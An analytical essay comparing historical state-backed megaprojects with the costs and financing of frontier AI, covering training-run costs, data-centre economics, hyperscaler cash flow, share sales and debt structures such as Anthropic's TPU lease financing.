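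Kennedy could not keep Apollo secret, so he openly asked Congress to accept its cost. The Soviet Union had just put the first human in space, and he wanted a contest the United States could win. According to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, he warned of "very heavy costs" in the speech proposing the Moon landing and said the country should not begin unless it was prepared to bear them. Funding then rose tenfold within a few years.

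Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) reports that employment on NASA's programmes fell 63 percent, from 394,000 that year to 144,000 in 1971. Much of this was normal, because designing and testing a rocket costs more than flying it. But NASA also cancelled three planned landings in 1970, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972. The agency's next budget proposal stated that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no money for 1974.

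Both programmes had one clear goal, and the government itself was the customer. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with federal energy research after the oil crisis of 1973, which had several goals and needed private companies to buy the results. President Carter called the energy problem "the moral equivalent of war", yet annual funding peaked at only 0.1 percent of GDP. Funding fell when oil prices dropped in the 1980s. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created to support fuel plants too risky for private industry, closed in 1986.

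Competition with a rival or an enemy strongly protects a project from cancellation while the threat lasts. Once the government has won or stopped worrying, that competition is no longer a reason to continue.

### What each kind of backing protects against

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe how state-owned firms in socialist economies lost money year after year but stayed open because the government covered their losses. Managers of such firms expect a rescue and act accordingly, whereas a firm with a hard budget constraint has to close if it can't pay its bills.

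*Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) surveys work that treats this as a problem of commitment, meaning that the government can't believably promise to refuse more money. Suppose a state spends $1 billion on a plant, then learns that it needs another $1 billion and will be worth $1.5 billion when finished. The state should never have started, but once the first billion is spent, finishing is the better choice. In general, if *I* is the initial spending, *R* the remaining cost and *V* the value when finished, a rescue makes sense for any bad project where *R* < *V* < *I* + *R*.

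A builder who expects a rescue has less reason to estimate honestly or control costs. This helps explain why state backing can raise both the chance of completion and the final cost. The rescue in this example is rational when it happens, unlike continuing a project out of attachment to sunk costs.

Governments and utilities have tried to make budgets harder to exceed. For the American airliner, the government set a cap and required manufacturers to contribute 25 percent, but it eased the contribution when they resisted. Westinghouse agreed to a fixed price, which held only as long as the company could pay.

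| Form of backing | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Lenders who refuse to lend or want high interest | The owner decides the remaining cost is too high |
| Charges on customers | Years of construction without income | The owner stops and tries to keep collecting |
| Treaty | A new government or a hostile vote in one country | The partners agree to stop, or to build no more than they promised |
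| Military urgency | Close scrutiny and competing claims on the budget | The war ends or the rival falls behind |
| Soft budget constraint | Running out of money after an overrun | The finished project would be worth less than the remaining cost |

Projects can also combine these protections. Vogtle had both guarantees and charges on customers. Concorde had a treaty and a British government that kept paying long after it stopped expecting a profit.

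### Why governments also cancel

State backing does not reliably protect a project. Governments cancelled many of the best-known abandoned projects, including the Superconducting Super Collider. Military projects can be cancelled too. The US Navy ended its A-12 attack aircraft program in January 1991 after spending just over $3 billion, and demanded $1.35 billion back from the contractor, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation*.

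One possible explanation is that governments cancel projects when they have to renew the funding every year, and finish them when they have committed themselves for longer. The cases so far allow a rough test of this.

| Project | Length of commitment | Paying foreign partners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSR-2 | Yearly | No | Cancelled |
| Boeing's airliner | Yearly | No | Cancelled |
| A-12 aircraft | Yearly | No | Cancelled |
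| Superconducting Super Collider | Yearly | Almost none | Cancelled |
| Manhattan project | Yearly, in secret | No | Finished |
| Apollo | Yearly | No | Finished |
| Space station | Yearly | Yes | Finished |
| Webb telescope | Yearly | Yes | Finished |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Several years | No | Closed |
| V.C. Summer | Standing law on customer charges | No | Abandoned |
| Vogtle | Long-term guaranteed loans | No | Finished |
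| Concorde | Treaty with no exit terms | Yes | Finished |
| Large Hadron Collider | Agreement among member states | Yes | Finished |

The length of a funding commitment explains little by itself about whether a project was finished. Sponsors finished four of the eight projects with yearly funding and three of the five with longer commitments, but with so few projects, that difference means little. V.C. Summer and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had lasting support in law, but those laws did not oblige anyone to continue.

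The form of the state's commitment predicts completion better. All four projects with paying foreign partners were completed, compared with three of the nine others. A partner can demand compensation or obstruct the government on another issue, as France could have obstructed British entry to the European Economic Community. This gives the government more reason to continue, even if the project itself is a bad one. Of the three projects completed without such partners, one was a wartime project, one was a response to a rival superpower, and one had large federal guarantees and a plant that was already well over half built.

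This evidence is suggestive at best. The list is of famous cases, not a fair sample, and the pattern appeared only after the cases were sorted in more than one way. Governments may also choose partners for the projects they already care about most. Classifying the projects takes some judgment too. For example, Britain and Canada contributed to the Manhattan Project, but the United States paid for nearly all of it.

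How support appears in a budget may also matter. In 1971, Congress ended yearly funding for Boeing's aircraft but agreed to guarantee bank loans for Lockheed, whose L-1011 airliner was in trouble. The votes were close, and Heppenheimer describes the federal role in both aircraft as unprecedented for commercial aviation. A guarantee requires little or no cash unless the borrower defaults, so legislators can approve it without cutting much else.

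In all these cases the backing also covered a fixed task, such as two reactors, 16 airliners or a landing on the Moon. Heath's government refused to pay for a larger Concorde while promising to finish the first version, and the US government ended Apollo's funding without paying for anything bigger. A government could likewise guarantee the loans for a group of AI data centres, and see them finished, without agreeing to pay for the next group.

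## Estimating the bill for frontier AI

Published estimates of the cost of the next generation of AI systems differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mostly because they measure different things.

| What the money pays for | Recent estimate | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chip use and energy for one record training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars | 2 to 3.5 times a year |
| One leading developer's compute for a year | $40 billion to $50 billion | 3 to 4 times a year |
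| One large site | $38 billion per gigawatt | Power of the largest site doubles every 10 months |
| The largest cloud companies' capital spending for a year | $777 billion | 1.9 times in 2026 |

These sums overlap. If Microsoft spends $38 billion on a site and OpenAI rents it for $9 billion a year, Microsoft recovers its money through the rent, so adding the two would count the same chips twice. The developer needs enough income to cover its yearly bill, but somebody has to raise the money for the industry's capital spending before that income arrives.

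### One training run

Cottier and colleagues provide the best historical baseline. Their cost for a run counts electricity and the value the chips lose as new ones improve, which they put at about 28 percent a year. If a chip costs *C*, including its share of servers and networking, and the run starts *t* years after the chip became available, then:

- value of a chip at the start = *C* × 10^(−0.14*t*)
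- cost of the run ≈ value at the start × chip-years used × 0.32

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 newly released chips at $40,000 each and, a year later, trains a model on all of them for 100 days. The chips cost $4 billion and are worth about $2.9 billion when the run starts. The run uses about 27,400 chip-years, so before electricity it costs about $256 million, or 6 percent of the purchase price.

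Cottier and colleagues applied this method to 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. The cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, it would rise from GPT-4's $40 million in 2023 to more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the estimates but gave nearly the same growth rate. The trend is therefore more reliable than the estimate for any single model.

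More recent estimates disagree about how fast the cost is growing. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about 2.0 times a year. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced an 18-fold increase. Epoch AI's dashboard gives 3.5 times a year. Depending on which rate is right, a record run in July 2026 cost between $400 million and $2.6 billion. The database may be missing the most expensive runs, because developers publish little about them.

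Even an accurate price for one run would greatly understate the cost of developing a model. Before the final run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of the research budget went to the final runs at three companies.

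| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the amount of computation in each released model, the speed of the chips and typical rental prices. These estimates are rough. One model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated cost for final runs, and leaving out that model's family reduces the final runs' share of the company's research spending from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. But at all three companies, research spending was at least four times the cost of the final runs.

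The bill for frontier AI is much larger than the price of a single run suggests. But a developer short of money could postpone experiments and still train a record model, at greater risk of choosing a poor design. Denain and Wu also note that a competitor who learns which ideas worked could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. The evidence for this is weak, since MiniMax's higher share fits the theory but Z.ai's doesn't. Copying also requires somebody else to keep paying for the exploration.

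### One developer

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate it would spend about $40 billion in a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly more than $15 billion.

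Growth this fast will almost certainly slow within a few years, whether or not AI turns out to be profitable. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach an annual rate of $640 billion by autumn 2028, not far below what all the largest cloud companies combined are spending on lasting assets in 2026.

Most of this money goes on research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it served customers. Compute appears to have cost more in the third quarter alone than in the first half, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

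Some of the increase came from higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments. Anthropic said this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but didn't say how much more. If the premium were 50 percent, the same compute would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the $1.7 billion saved would have turned the quarter's $567 million operating loss into a profit. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its own infrastructure opens.

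Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Rijo reports that these commitments run over the next two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, only slightly more than Anthropic spends now. The payments will probably vary from year to year, and the company would have to sign more contracts to keep growing at its present rate.

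### One site

Developers and cloud companies measure large data centres by their electrical power. A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

To compare the two, Epoch AI converts the up-front cost into a yearly charge that repays the purchase and provides a return on the money. The charge is 24 percent of the price for servers and networking, and 13 percent for buildings and power equipment, which last longer. The total is about $8.5 billion a year. Working backwards from these rates gives a rough split of the up-front cost between the two categories.

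| | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $24 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Buildings, power equipment and cooling | $14 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity, staff, maintenance and other running costs | | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion |

Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the running costs, on Epoch AI's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and equipment that draws 71 percent of its maximum power. If the price of electricity doubled, the yearly cost of the site would rise by only about 7 percent. Epoch AI also assumes that the site takes all its power from the grid. A developer that can't get a connection would probably pay more for power from its own generators.

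Other estimates depend partly on what counts as a gigawatt. In separate work, Epoch AI puts a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the brokerage Bernstein estimates that close to a third of the cost goes to mechanical and electrical systems. Generators and turbines account for about 6 percent of the total and transformers for about 5 percent.

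Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the cost per gigawatt stayed the same, the cost of the largest site would grow by a factor of about 2.3 each year, close to the long-run growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found for the cost of training runs.

### The whole industry

The hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, here Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending of $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, though it doesn't list the companies it counts. The average analyst forecast is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from then until 2030. Analysts therefore expect spending to level off soon, but at a higher level than today's.

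Such forecasts can be badly wrong. Even the companies' own spending plans changed within the year. Fitzgerald shows that in January, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend a little over $640 billion in 2026, and by October they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

Computing power could keep growing even if spending stayed level. If chip performance per dollar kept rising by about 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI has found since 2023, a constant chip budget would buy about five times as much computing power in 2031 as in 2027.

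Comparing the spending with national output better shows how much room is left. Epoch AI estimates that investment in data centres, computer hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at about 0.4 percent. The 1.4 percent includes ordinary computing, so the increase of 0.7 percentage points is a fairer measure of AI's share, but even that is larger than either programme's peak.

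The hyperscaler totals are an imperfect measure of AI spending too. They include construction outside the United States and assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and they leave out smaller companies that buy AI chips.

### Delays and rising estimates

Atif Ansar, an Oxford researcher who has written with Flyvbjerg, says in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine in ten data centres are delayed, by an average of 34 percent. A two-year project would then take about two years and eight months. Ansar mainly blames planners' optimism, because the waiting times for power and equipment are known in advance.

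Ansar also co-founded Foresight Works, which sells software for keeping projects on schedule and does about 40 percent of its business with data centres, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its figures draw on private information from investors, and outsiders can't check how it chose the projects. The claim is still plausible because delays are common in almost every kind of large project, but a 34 percent delay doesn't mean that costs overran by 34 percent.

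Ansar says a three-month delay can wipe out a data centre's net present value, which is the value today of its future earnings minus its costs. On Epoch AI's figures, a finished one-gigawatt site sitting idle would cost its owner about $1.9 billion a quarter in capital charges. If the chips hadn't arrived, the charge would be less than $0.5 billion. An owner who can postpone chip deliveries when construction runs late will therefore avoid most of that charge.

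Delays can also reduce spending for a while. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

The estimated cost of the Michigan campus rose from $7 billion in 2025 to $16 billion in 2026. Tolomia presents this as part of a general increase in costs and gives several examples. Power transformers cost 77 percent more than in 2019, and data centre construction jobs pay up to 30 percent more than ordinary construction jobs. In one survey, almost half of respondents had seen tender prices rise by 6 to 15 percent in a year, and another 21 percent had seen larger increases.

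These increases are real but much too small to explain the rise in the Michigan estimate. A 15 percent increase would take $7 billion to about $8 billion. Most of the other $8 billion probably comes from a larger design, or from a second figure that includes things the first left out. Both Michigan figures are estimates made before the campus was finished, so we can't calculate the final overrun from them. Approved budgets and final costs for a few dozen completed sites would be much better evidence.

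Construction overruns would also matter less for a data centre than for a tunnel. If the buildings and power equipment on Epoch AI's typical site cost 50 percent more than planned, the owner would pay another $7 billion, or 18 percent of the total. Most of the remaining budget goes on factory-made equipment. Its price can also rise, but a buyer usually knows it before ordering.

### Building in phases

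Physicists could not use the part-built Superconducting Super Collider, but each building on a data centre campus can begin operating as soon as it has power and chips.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works for Anthropic. Lenders have committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease. They are releasing the money as the equipment arrives, in about 16 stages averaging about $2.2 billion each, over a little more than a year. If deliveries stopped after four average stages, $8.6 billion of equipment would already be in place and usable. The buildings are going up at five sites, and at one, Lake Mariner, rent becomes due as each building is delivered.

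Early phases can also earn money towards later ones, but only a small part of what they need. Suppose a company builds a $38 billion site in four equal phases. It pays for one every six months, and each opens six months after payment and earns $2.5 billion a year after running costs. By the time the company pays for the last phase, the first two will have earned $3.75 billion, about a tenth of the total cost. Construction is so fast that early phases have little time to earn, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere. The more important benefit of building in phases is that the company can stop after any of them and keep what it has finished.

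Owners can also find other uses for the chips. A developer that finishes a training run can use its chips for experiments or to serve customers, and a company with spare chips can rent them out. SpaceX, which builds its own AI models, now rents data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

Contracts limit this flexibility, since Anthropic has agreed to lease the Google chips for five years whatever happens to its revenue. If it stopped paying, the creditors could have the equipment sold. But a large AI developer is most likely to default when others are also cutting back, and the chips would then sell for much less than they do during a shortage.

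### How long chips stay useful

Chips make a data centre easy to build in stages, but they also lose value quickly. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the performance a dollar buys improves by about 38 percent a year, while Epoch AI's more recent figure is 49 percent. If the price of an old chip falls just enough to give the same performance per dollar as a new one, its remaining value is as follows.

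| Age of chip | Value left at 38% improvement a year | Value left at 49% improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% | 67% |
| 3 years | 38% | 30% |
| 5 years | 20% | 14% |
| 7 years | 10% | 6% |

Actual resale prices could be higher or lower because the improvement comes in bursts. Epoch AI found almost none up to mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Old chips also hold their value when new ones are scarce. The high price Anthropic paid for short-term compute suggests that new chips were scarce in 2026.

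The yearly cost of a site depends more on the life of its chips than on almost anything else. In Epoch AI's model, the $8.5 billion rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The model's 24 percent yearly charge corresponds to a life of five to six years at a return of 8 to 10 percent. Epoch AI based its main assumption partly on the lifespans hyperscalers use in their accounts, but companies choose those lifespans themselves, and longer ones make their profits look higher.

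A chip that has lost most of its resale value can still be worth running, because a finished site only needs to earn more than its running costs of $0.9 billion a year. The full yearly cost is $8.5 billion, so the price of compute could fall almost 90 percent below the break-even level before closing the site made sense. But if a site can't get more power, its owner may replace working chips early, because newer ones do more with the same electricity.

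Better chips make old ones less valuable, but they also make them cheaper to replace. If computing power per dollar grows 49 percent a year, the compute that costs $24 billion today would cost about $3.3 billion in five years. A developer that kept its present amount of compute could operate for a small fraction of what it spends now. The bill is so large because developers want several times more compute every year. If money ran short, they could give up that growth and keep running the systems they already have.

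## Checking who can pay

Companies can pay for data centres from their own cash, share sales or borrowing. Each source usually shows signs of strain before it runs out, and by autumn 2026 all three showed some.

### The companies' own cash

A business's operating cash flow is the money it takes in from customers minus what it pays to run. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared operating cash flow with capital spending at the five hyperscalers, using their filings with the US regulator. Between early 2023 and early 2026, capital spending grew about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. If both trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

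That forecast was accurate. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that in the first nine months of 2026 the five companies had $556.9 billion of capital spending and $542.9 billion of operating cash flow. Their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was therefore about minus $14 billion, down from $143.5 billion a year earlier. Capital spending had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

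The third-quarter figures for each company come from Wang's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), except Oracle's, which cover the three months to August and come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trends | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | −$5.4 billion |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
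| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | $18.6 billion |
| All five | Third quarter of 2026 | −$31.5 billion |

The forecast was more accurate for the group than for its individual members. Alphabet and Meta went negative well before their trends crossed, although Alphabet also had to pay a $5.2 billion European Union fine that quarter. Amazon's deficit was larger than the combined deficit of all five companies, because the other four had a combined surplus of about $2 billion. One company's spending plans can therefore move the group's crossing date by several months.

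A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter. Companies pay for equipment at once, but they spread the cost over the years they expect to use it when they calculate profit. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying its servers generally have useful lives of six years. If Alphabet buys $60 billion of servers, its cash falls by $60 billion immediately, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year.

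A company short of cash can pay its shareholders less, but the hyperscalers have already made most of the cuts they can. Ehsan reports that they cut share buybacks by 83 percent, to $13.6 billion in nine months. Stopping the remaining buybacks and all dividends would have saved another $50.6 billion, about 9 percent of their capital spending. They also have savings. Meta alone has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

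In the third quarter, the five companies had about $200 billion of operating cash flow and $230 billion of capital spending. If outside investors refused to provide any more money, the companies could keep paying dividends by cutting capital spending by about a fifth. After that, capital spending could grow as fast as operating cash flow, which has recently grown 23 percent a year. That would be a severe slowdown, but the companies would still be spending far more than they did in 2025. This assumes that operating cash flow holds up, but some of it now comes from AI developers who pay their cloud bills with investors' money.

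A fall in operating cash flow would be the clearest sign that this source was running out. So far it is rising, and Amazon's grew 29 percent in the year to September. But analysts don't expect it to catch up with spending soon. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) describes a Reuters analysis in which the five companies' capital spending is expected to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their operating cash flow by $340 billion. Wang reports that the rating agency S&P expects the hyperscalers and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

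### Selling shares

In June 2026, Alphabet made the largest share sale ever by a company already on the stock market. FactSet (2026) puts it at $84.75 billion, but only $44.75 billion of that was for general purposes such as AI. Alphabet set aside most of the other $40 billion for taxes on its employees' share awards, which leaves it more cash for other uses.

Anthropic went public in November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, that would cover its compute for about two years, not counting customer revenue. If its compute bill kept growing fourfold a year, the money would last about one year. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above that price, according to Fortune.

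Selling new shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, and a falling price makes this worse. On October 29 Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent, their largest one-day fall ever. In *豪赌AI烧穿现金牛，这次，市场不再“奖励烧钱”！*, Zhang puts the loss at about $500 billion and attributes it partly to slower growth in search advertising, so investors were not reacting only to the cost of AI. Even after the fall, Alphabet was worth about $3.5 trillion, so it could have raised $100 billion by selling new investors a little under 3 percent of the company, if the sale hadn't pushed the price down much further.

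Smaller companies have had more trouble. SB Energy, a data centre developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, postponed its stock-market listing in the autumn. So did Firmus Grid, an Australian company backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Jeong (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. Postponed listings are a better sign of trouble than a one-day fall in share prices, because they show which companies can't sell shares on terms they will accept. By that test, some builders could no longer raise money by selling shares by November, but Anthropic still could.

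### Borrowing

The hyperscalers used to borrow very little for construction. FactSet calculates that new debt equalled 9 percent of their capital spending in the 2024 financial year and 32 percent in the year to mid-2026. Zhang reports that Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Most of them can still afford this. Four of the five have total debt of about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less. Oracle owes considerably more relative to its earnings, largely because it is building data centres for OpenAI. In July 2026 S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one level above "speculative grade", the category for risky borrowers.

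FactSet also counts about $820 billion of lease-related commitments, mostly for data centres, that don't yet appear as liabilities in the five companies' accounts. According to ifeng's *Meta出现13年来首次负现金流，AI为最大元凶* (2026), an S&P executive admitted that the agency can't see everything these companies owe, because much of it is in leases and private loans.

Reluctant lenders usually order fewer new bonds and demand more interest compared with safe government debt. Both had begun by the autumn. Investors placed orders for 2.5 times the $25 billion of bonds Amazon offered in the summer, down from 3.2 times in March. Ifeng also reports that the extra interest on AI-related bonds had clearly risen. Neither change means that lenders are refusing to lend, but borrowing usually gets more expensive before they stop.

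### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips and buildings

Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind it, of which $34.5 billion was for chips. The chip financing works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this deal, borrows the $34.5 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders.
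3. The company buys the chips as they arrive, already mounted in racks, and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers a shortfall on most of the debt.

To get the chips, Anthropic therefore needs only enough income to make the payments, not the full $34.5 billion. A separate company holds the lease, the racks and the debt, so lenders know exactly what they have a claim on. This also lets Broadcom, which benefits when customers use more TPUs, limit what it might owe, reportedly to $29 billion.

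The debt has three layers.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Covered by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If there are losses, investors in A1 and A2 get their money back before investors in B. Suppose Anthropic defaults when AI XPV Platform still owes $20 billion on A1 and A2 and $3 billion on B, and the racks sell for $14 billion. The A1 and A2 investors receive all $14 billion, Broadcom pays them the missing $6 billion, and the B investors get nothing.

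Investors in B receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than investors in A2, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as the most Broadcom's guarantee could be worth to investors, because A2 is also first in line for repayment and would be safer than B even without the guarantee.

Even that limit applies only to a deal with a small unguaranteed portion. Some investors were willing to lend $4.5 billion against Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks, which is good evidence that they trusted the company to some extent. But it doesn't show that anyone would have lent the whole $34.5 billion on those terms at 8.5 percent. Broadcom guaranteed 87 percent of the debt, and without that guarantee Anthropic might have had to pay much more or accept fewer chips.

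The data centres have separate loans. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion before construction began. They will lease the finished buildings to Fluidstack, a data centre operator, which will supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, for example, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt.

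The $3.2 billion loan for Lake Mariner still has an interest rate of 7.75 percent, two percentage points more than the A2 debt. Google's promise takes effect only when the lease on each building begins, so it doesn't protect lenders from construction delays. For that protection, they rely on the developer, TeraWulf, which has committed to fund finishing the buildings.

In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion when it announced its plan. Lenders agreed to much of the debt before that figure rose above $47 billion in May. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone now want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in a similar way by 2028.

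This is strong evidence about one borrower, but it may not apply to the rest of the industry. If Broadcom gave a similar guarantee for each of 20 gigawatts, its maximum exposure would be about $580 billion, not far below the $700 billion that all five hyperscalers together owed in mid-2026. Its exposure at any one time would be lower, because customers would be repaying older loans. Broadcom and Google also earn money from selling or renting out AI chips, so a collapse in demand for AI would hurt them just as their customers defaulted, when lenders would most need the guarantees.

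### Borrowing became harder in the autumn

A fall in borrowing soon tested Epoch AI's conclusion. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that borrowers worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. Monthly totals vary a lot because a single deal can be enormous. Ehsan reports that Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds on October 29, its first bond sale in US dollars since 2017. That sale was larger than the September total, so the market was still open to the strongest borrowers.

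Most of the trouble was at weaker companies, especially neoclouds, which are younger companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Shares in CoreWeave, a large neocloud, fell by almost 25 percent in one week in October. One of its bonds became so cheap that it yielded more than 15 percent, and bond prices implied a more than 60 percent chance that the company would miss a payment. CoreWeave signs leases on data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter periods. If demand fell, it would still owe rent after its customers left.

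Other builders still had to raise most of the money they needed. Parekh reports that another neocloud, Nebius, had perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion it needed for its planned five gigawatts. SB Energy needed $174 billion to fulfil its contracts, mostly with OpenAI, and had not yet completed a data centre. The British company Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, out of almost 500,000 planned.

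CoreWeave then recovered some of its losses. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was 168 percent higher than a year earlier and that its shares rose 30.8 percent in a week. CoreWeave still planned to borrow at least another $4 billion. But within a month of the October bond prices, the recovery gave forecasters reason to doubt that those prices proved neoclouds were finished.

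Epoch AI's claim therefore held up for Anthropic and the largest cloud companies, at least until early December, but it would not hold for every company that builds for them. This matters because AI developers have left some of the risk with those builders. Nscale has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic for a site in West Virginia, but Jeong reports that Anthropic may be able to cancel if Nscale can't fund construction or misses its deadlines. Anthropic would then avoid paying for the site but would have to find the compute elsewhere.

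If neoclouds fail, stronger companies will probably take over some of their sites and customers. The research firm Gartner expects financial pressure to end the independence of more than 80 percent of neoclouds (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*). Investors could lose a lot of money while the chips stayed in use.

### Stargate and the cancelled data centres

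Stargate, which originally aimed for ten gigawatts of capacity, is the best-known AI plan to have shrunk. Its sites in Britain and Norway have been halted, and MEED reports that Oracle moved several of its completion dates for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Money may have influenced some of these decisions, but Jeong attributes the delays at some sites to problems with power and permits.

Work has continued on Stargate's main campus, in Abilene, Texas, despite OpenAI's decision not to expand it. Long Yue reports in *甲骨文电话会* that by September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings there, with 75 percent of the capacity. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at the site. Oracle said that possible delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin wouldn't affect its forecasts for the financial year, partly because large sites open in stages.

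In the wider industry, the data company RegLayer found at least 47 large American projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that authorities had blocked, in 2026. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) describes all 47 as having fallen through, but the count includes projects that are merely late. The brokerage Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of planned US capacity credible, but many of the plans it assessed may never have had land, power or a customer.

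Construction had not begun by June 2026 on 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025, or 90 percent, according to figures in MEED from the research company GlobalData. GlobalData thought 31 of those 526 were highly likely to go ahead and 108 were unlikely to. A large AI data centre usually takes at least two to three years to permit, power and build, so it isn't surprising that most hadn't started. It is more worrying that 149 projects announced in 2023 hadn't started either.

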